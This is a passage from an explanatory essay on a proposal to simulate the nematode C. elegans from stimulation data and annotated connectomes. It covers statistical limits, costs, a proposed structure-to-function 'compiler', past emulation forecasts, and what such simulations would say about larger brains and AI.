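Paralysis removes the feedback from the worm's bending body. An input that never varies has s = 0 in the formula for the standard error, so no amount of recording can determine its weight. Haspel and colleagues reply that the worms could instead be restrained or free to move, and that each option has its difficulties. They also suggest using existing recordings of freely moving worms to test and refine the finished model. Such a test could well expose a missing influence, but they write that these recordings "do not reveal causality", so researchers could not reliably use them to determine that influence. That would require stimulating neurons in moving worms, which the time estimate does not include.

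Calcium signals are a less serious problem, at least for the schedule. Haspel and colleagues call the indicators "a reasonable proxy for neuronal activity", but they estimate 100 observations in 10 seconds by counting each of ten scans a second as new information. If the signal takes about a second to change, neighbouring scans are nearly identical, and the 10 seconds contain only about ten independent observations. Getting 100 would take 100 seconds, raising the total from 250 hours to 2,500.

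If every observation required a separate pulse of light, at the 30-second intervals of Randi's atlas, the total would be 75,000 hours of worm time, or about ten months of continuous imaging with ten worms at once. Even that would be feasible for a well-funded laboratory, and the estimate is too pessimistic because a model can learn from overlapping responses. A slow signal is a bigger problem when it hides the order in which neurons respond, which longer recording does not fix. Sensors that report voltage directly would help. Haspel and colleagues list them as an option, and Boyden and Kording leave the choice between voltage and calcium open. Voltage changes faster than calcium, so the microscope would probably have to run closer to the preferred 100 scans a second.

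Differences between worms are the hardest to deal with, because the plan depends on pooling data from many animals. Haspel and colleagues propose measuring this variation. With enough experiments, they say, researchers could learn how each input-output function varies across worms, then sample from that distribution to create a varied cohort of simulated worms.

With 900 worms, only about six would show the effect of stimulating any given neuron. Six are enough for a rough average, but an estimate of the variance between worms would have a standard error of about 63 percent, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. With 50,000 worms, that error would fall to about 8 percent.

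Measuring more worms would still not show which properties occur together if each property is measured in different worms. In the earlier example, both worms have a net input of 2, but one has 3 units of excitation and 1 of inhibition, and the other has 5 and 3. If experimenters measure excitation in some worms and inhibition in others, they learn that excitation is 3 or 5 and inhibition is 1 or 3, but not that the high values occur together. If they then combine these values at random to simulate worms, half of the simulated worms will have a net input of 0 or 4, which no real worm has.

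Annotated connectomes could solve this if the molecules at a synapse reveal how strong it is, since one map would then show both values in the same animal. That is presumably one reason Boyden and Kording call for several kinds of experiment on each worm. They complain that the existing molecular, wiring and activity data come from different animals, which makes the data hard to combine. But one aim of the project is to find out whether molecules do predict the strength of a connection.

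### The price, and who would pay it

Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 revision contains a budget. The best public estimate comes from Haspel, who told Wired in March 2025 that the project would take up to ten years, tens of millions of dollars and 100,000 to 200,000 worms.

That is more than a hundred times the 900 worms in the 2024 revision. The formula allows either number, because it counts only the total recording time. In the 2023 text, Haspel and colleagues illustrated the same 900,000 seconds with 90,000 worms recorded for 10 seconds each, and their original abstract spoke of scaling to "hundreds of thousands of experiments". Haspel's larger number is much more realistic for measuring pairs of neurons and individual variation. A single set-up processing 50,000 worms a year would need two to four years, leaving most of the decade for building the tools and fitting the model.

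Connectomes could take up much of the budget. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for 302 neurons. Recent projects on larval zebrafish have brought the cost down to roughly $100 per neuron. At that price a worm would cost about $30,000, and mapping 1 percent of 50,000 worms would cost $15 million, not including molecular labelling. Haspel and colleagues say only that they would map "a fraction of the animals". Unless expansion microscopy turns out to be much cheaper, that fraction will have to be small.

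Tens of millions of dollars is a modest sum for a large scientific project, but it is far more than earlier attempts had. Dalrymple has said that $1 million in seed money would have saved Nemaload from cancellation. The field is also small, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They recommend focused research organisations (independent teams set up to build one tool or dataset) and start-ups with reliable long-term funding. The worm project would suit such a team because it needs geneticists, microscope builders and programmers to work for years on one dataset.

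As of December 2026, no funder appears to have publicly committed money to the full experiment, and no laboratory appears to have begun it. In their 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues noted that the project assumed thousands of hours of experiments but had disclosed no specific numbers or funding proposals. In October 2025, Boyden and Kording still presented the worm as the test bed for "a first actual attempt". *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (Asterisk, 2025), by Michael Skuhersky, a co-author of the preprint, describes much better data and tools than in the 2010s but little progress towards a simulated brain.

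## What a simulated worm would show about larger brains and artificial networks

Haspel and colleagues hope that simulating the worm will make larger brains easier to simulate, but they concede that researchers could not simply repeat the experiment on a person. A human cortical neuron has on the order of 10,000 inputs, and they write that measuring its input-output function by stimulation seems infeasible.

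Their formula for recording time shows how infeasible. Suppose the function has one term for each input and one for each pair of inputs, which makes about 50 million terms. If c, the penalty for correlated inputs, has its worst-case value of 3, the recording time is

T = 3² × 50,000,000 × 10 s = 4.5 billion seconds,

or about 143 years. With worms, a laboratory can divide the recording among thousands of animals, because each has the same named neurons. Human cortical neurons have no such counterparts in other people, so one person would have to supply all 143 years.

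### Predicting function from a scan

After stimulating and recording a worm's neurons, researchers would map the same worm's annotated connectome. This would give them both the structure and the measured input-output function of each neuron. A machine-learning model trained on many such pairs might learn to predict function from structure, and researchers could then apply it to brains that they can scan but cannot stimulate neuron by neuron. Haspel and colleagues compare this approach to the Rosetta Stone, which helped scholars read hieroglyphs because it carried the same text in Greek.

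In a simplified example, suppose synapses with 20 receptors of some type produce a response of 0.2 in the worm, and synapses with 40 produce 0.4. The model learns that each receptor adds 0.01, so it predicts 0.3 for a scanned synapse with 30 receptors that nobody has stimulated. Real synapses are more complicated because a receptor can be present without working.

In their October 2025 essay, Boyden and Kording divide the problem into how molecules give a neuron its electrical behaviour and how neurons together produce the activity of a brain. To find out what the molecules do, they suggest either computer modelling in the style of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, or experiments that control proteins with light. They would check the result by deleting an ion channel from the model and comparing it with living worms gene-edited to lack the same channel.

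Boyden and Kording also point out that biologists have learned about large nervous systems from small ones before. Work on the sea slug *Aplysia* and on the cluster of neurons that drives a crab's stomach revealed general principles that also held in mammals, such as how certain enzymes regulate the strength of synapses. These findings are a good reason to expect principles to carry over, but they are not evidence that the numbers needed to translate a scan into a simulation would carry over too.

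In March 2026, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, including Haspel and Boyden, published *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, a paper on this idea. They call the translator a "compiler", after the programs that turn human-written code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler would take an annotated connectome and return the strength, speed and noisiness of each synapse, along with the electrical properties of each part of a neuron. It would give a range of likely values for each, because synapses that look alike can behave differently.

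The paper is a proposal, and the group has not built a compiler or reported a new experiment. The group cites earlier findings that make the idea plausible. In some classes of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial part of the variation in response, and electron microscope images can reveal which neurotransmitter a synapse uses. But the group says the paired data needed to train a compiler do not exist. In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues also call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge, though two of the survey's five authors also co-wrote the compiler paper.

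The best argument for trying is that scanning is improving much faster than recording. By the group's rough figures, a dollar bought about a billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of expansion microscopy in 2015 and about 100 billion in 2024. The scale of electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years. The scanning figures leave out the cost of tracing neurons through the images, which can be much larger than the cost of taking them. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes an earlier estimate that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. The essay's author, who also worked on the survey, once found brain emulation absurd but now sees a path to it.

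Kording and colleagues want the community to agree on tests before anyone announces results. A compiler should predict, for example, how a synapse responds under a drug that was absent from the training data. Their preferred first test is the retina, where the input is light, the output is spikes, and biologists know the cell types well. If the compiler does not work even there, they write, "the program fails." They also propose using the worm to test whether molecular annotation improves predictions beyond what the connectome alone allows. In the preprint, the worm was supposed to supply the translation for larger brains, but in the newer paper it is one of several places to try the method, a more modest and probably more realistic role.

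### Would a worm's translation work in a mammal?

Most of the cortex's signalling depends on millisecond spikes, which most worm neurons do not fire. If a spiking neuron fires when its input reaches 1, two inputs of 0.6 that arrive 5 milliseconds apart will add up and make it fire. If they arrive 50 milliseconds apart, the first will have mostly faded before the second arrives, and the neuron will not fire. A neuron that changes voltage gradually would respond somewhat in both cases. A microscope that scans a worm ten times a second could not distinguish the two cases.

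The compiler has an advantage here over a direct translation into input-output functions, because it predicts the properties of synapses and membranes, from which a simulation can compute whether the neuron spikes. But it can only learn about molecules that appear in its training data. The worm has no voltage-gated sodium channels, the proteins that produce most spikes in mammals, so a compiler trained only on worms could not learn what these channels do, however many worms were used.

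Another problem is the small number of different examples. Recording 50,000 worms provides data on the same 302 neurons many times over, with individual variation. Kording and colleagues think a useful compiler would need paired measurements across hundreds of synapse classes and states, each under several kinds of perturbation. They also say it is unclear whether a compiler trained on one species would work well on another.

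So the translation would almost certainly need retraining on mammalian tissue. Haspel and colleagues partly expect this, since they suggest collecting similar data from human brain organoids, small clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells. Unlike an organoid or a retina, the worm offers a complete nervous system in a behaving animal. Researchers could build models of all 302 neurons from scans, run them together, and compare the result with a whole animal whose neurons they had also stimulated.

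That comparison matters because small errors might accumulate. If a signal passes through ten neurons in a row and the compiler overestimates the strength of every connection by 10 percent, the signal comes out 2.6 times too large (1.1¹⁰). If the errors are randomly high or low, the typical error in the signal is only about 32 percent (10 × √10). Kording and colleagues do not know which case is closer to the truth. They note that artificial networks still work when engineers round off their weights, but rounding errors are mostly random. Preserving and labelling tissue can distort it in the same direction every time, and such errors compound. The worm would be a good place to measure how much these errors grow.

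### What the long failure implies

People interested in whole-brain emulation have long used the worm as a gauge of progress. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), a post on the web forum LessWrong, Jeff Kaufman found only three projects that had tried to simulate a complete worm, and none had got very far. Kaufman concluded that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away.

In the comments, Kaufman explained the figure. Work on the worm had already taken 25 years and might take another 10. A human seemed to need about 100 times as much discovery, but early success might attract ten times as much effort. That gives 35 × 100 / 10 = 350 years, "with very wide error bars". The factor of 100 is a guess. A commenter replied that the Human Genome Project had gone slowly for years while its methods matured, then finished quickly. Kaufman doubted that the worm's methods would transfer in the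 same way, because worms are thin and transparent and learn very little. Kaufman later softened the forecast to no human uploads this century.

Ten years later, the pseudonymous user niconiconi returned to the question in *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. OpenWorm had stalled and Nemaload had ended, so niconiconi repeated Kaufman's pessimistic conclusion. In updates to the post, niconiconi then attributed the failure to undeveloped recording technology and a lack of money. One commenter compared simulating the worm to landing a rocket upright, arguing that if a poorly funded laboratory had failed to do that in 1980, nobody should have concluded that it would take centuries. Kaufman replied that forecasting human emulation from the worm was more like forecasting a Mars colony from rocket landings.

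Defenders of the worm as a target for simulation are right that the failure to simulate it is only weak evidence about how hard the problem is. If the worm is easy to simulate with the right data, an attempt without that data would still almost certainly fail, say with a probability of 95 percent. If the worm is hard to simulate even with the data, the probability might be 99 percent. A failed attempt without the data therefore raises the odds that the worm is hard to simulate by a factor of only 99/95, or about 1.04.

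But Kaufman was forecasting a date, and a lack of money delays a project just as a lack of knowledge does. If someone runs the experiment that Haspel and colleagues propose and the simulation still fails, that will be much stronger evidence that the problem is hard than anything that has happened since 1986.

Recent demonstrations with flies also leave the question open. In 2026 the Janelia research campus released a connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries signals between brain and body. Videos soon appeared of the "fly brain" playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model had been overtrained on one track and made little use of visual input. Other projects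 relied on the trick that the digital sphinx was built to expose. They trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or changed the connectome's own connection strengths by training, so the fly's wiring had little effect on the result.

Patrick Mineault, a co-author of the compiler paper, thinks the videos are good fun but that nobody has uploaded a fly. Mineault gives more credit to a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, in which every neuron has the same properties and each connection's strength is its synapse count multiplied by the same constant. Even this crude model could show simple behaviours, such as responding when its sugar-sensing neurons were activated. Mineault also notes that wiring drives much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning plays a large part in the mammalian cortex. Success with flies would therefore be a poor guide to how much a scan would help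 in simulating a mouse brain.

### A chip that researchers could simulate but not explain

Kording's own earlier work gives a reason to doubt that neuroscientists would understand the worm even if the simulation project succeeded completely. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the silicon, traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, and written a program that simulates every one of them. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three behaviours. They then analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

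| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Relating a transistor's activity to screen brightness | Strong tuning in a few transistors | The tuned transistors shown do not directly control brightness |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
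| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences between regions | It missed a real influence in Pitfall |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that track the chip's clock and its memory signal | These say little about how the chip processes information |

They also removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 had no effect, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two. Those 385 perform simple operations such as adding, which one game happened to need while starting up and another did not, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

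Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods would not produce a real understanding of the brain, however much data they were given. They meant the kind of understanding engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between registers and an adder. They acknowledged that brains differ from chips in many ways but saw little reason to think the methods work better on brains.

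The simulated chip has everything that Kording wants for the worm. Its wiring is complete, the input-output function of every part is exact, and experimenters can perturb whatever they like and predict the result. Yet perturbing the chip by removing transistors produced a list of causes that explained very little. This does not contradict the case for stimulating neurons, because the purpose of stimulation in the preprint is to build a simulation, and the chip shows that exact parts make a good one. But it does show that a simulation can predict what a system will do without explaining how the system works.

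Haspel and colleagues say that the ability to simulate is one of several things neuroscientists mean by "understanding", and that a validated model is only the first step. Researchers would then run experiments inside the model and interpret its activity in terms such as memory and decision-making. Jonas and Kording could already run unlimited experiments inside their chip, so access alone is not enough to produce understanding. They thought better experiments might have helped. If the chip had repeated a single sum, removing transistors would have shown which ones do addition. A simulated worm would make that kind of experiment easier. Researchers could, for instance, hold most of the neurons constant while one circuit does one job, though they would still have to guess which job to isolate.

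### Would a complete description be short enough to understand?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap, a machine-learning researcher, and Kording raise a more basic worry. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers can inspect all of the trained network's millions of weights, but nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights.

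Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a short description. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but any small set of rules for Go leaves out a great deal that matters. They report that efforts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had mostly stalled at about 100,000 parameters, far too many for a person to grasp. They expect the brain to be at least as hard to compress, since much of what it knows is arbitrary facts about the world.

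By that standard, the worm model could be unintelligible too. With the preprint's working estimate of 10,000 terms per neuron, the model's 302 neurons would need about 3 million weights, 30 times as many as the compressed image network has. If each neuron needed only 30 terms, one per synapse, the model would have about 9,000 weights. That is still a lot, but they might fall into patterns that a person could learn. One question Haspel and colleagues say the project could answer is whether a small number of principles can capture the dynamics of a nervous system.

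Lillicrap and Kording attribute the complexity of trained networks mainly to what the networks learn from the world. A worm learns little, and its genes specify much of its nervous system, so a short description is more likely to exist for a worm's nervous system than for a person's. But this also makes the worm less informative about people, whose brains are shaped far more by learning.

The 2019 paper also recommends a different approach, in which neuroscientists study how brains develop and learn, and suggests using optogenetics to perturb the signals that matter for learning. The preprint postpones the study of learning and proposes using optogenetics to measure the mature nervous system. Kording can consistently want both, but the 2019 paper's argument implies that learning, which the worm project leaves out for now, is the part most likely to lead to understanding.

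Artificial networks offer some evidence on how much complete access to a network helps explain it. Researchers can record every unit in a language model, alter any weight and rerun the training, which no biologist can do with a brain. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers use this access to try to work out what the parts of a network do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as having many intriguing results but little agreement on an overall framework. Access has clearly been useful, but it has not produced an account of these networks like the one engineers have of the 6502 microprocessor.

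The preprint's plan to fit the worm with transformers could bring the same difficulty into neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026) argues more generally that scientists who could not understand the brain may end up with a model they cannot understand either. Kording seems to share part of this worry. The compiler paper cites Kording's 2026 essay *Forward vs Inverse problems*, whose subtitle says that high-performing machine learning usually reveals little about how the world works. On the Juan Benet Podcast, Kording argues for reading the brain's wiring in molecular detail and then building compilers and simulations. A compiler with biologically meaningful outputs would be easier to examine than a transformer, because a person can look up what a given synapse strength means, but it would not explain how a few thousand such strengths made the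 worm turn left.

### The hope for better AI

Haspel and colleagues also suggest that the worm could inspire AI systems "orders of magnitude more efficient than current ones", because its nervous system is compact and uses very little energy. This is the weakest part of their case. A worm's nervous system uses little energy partly because it does little, so it should be compared with an artificial controller that does equally little. Some of the energy saving may also come from the physical material of neurons, which a simulation on an ordinary computer would not reproduce. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that learning rules and architectures are what engineers can reuse, a model without learning leaves out much of what engineers would want.

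Kording's later statements are more careful. With Boyden, he says only that circuit motifs from the worm "might inspire" new designs, and the compiler paper says that better knowledge of local circuits "may or may not help AI directly". Zanichelli and colleagues also mention the hope that AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. Simulating a worm could contribute to that only by helping researchers learn to emulate much larger brains.
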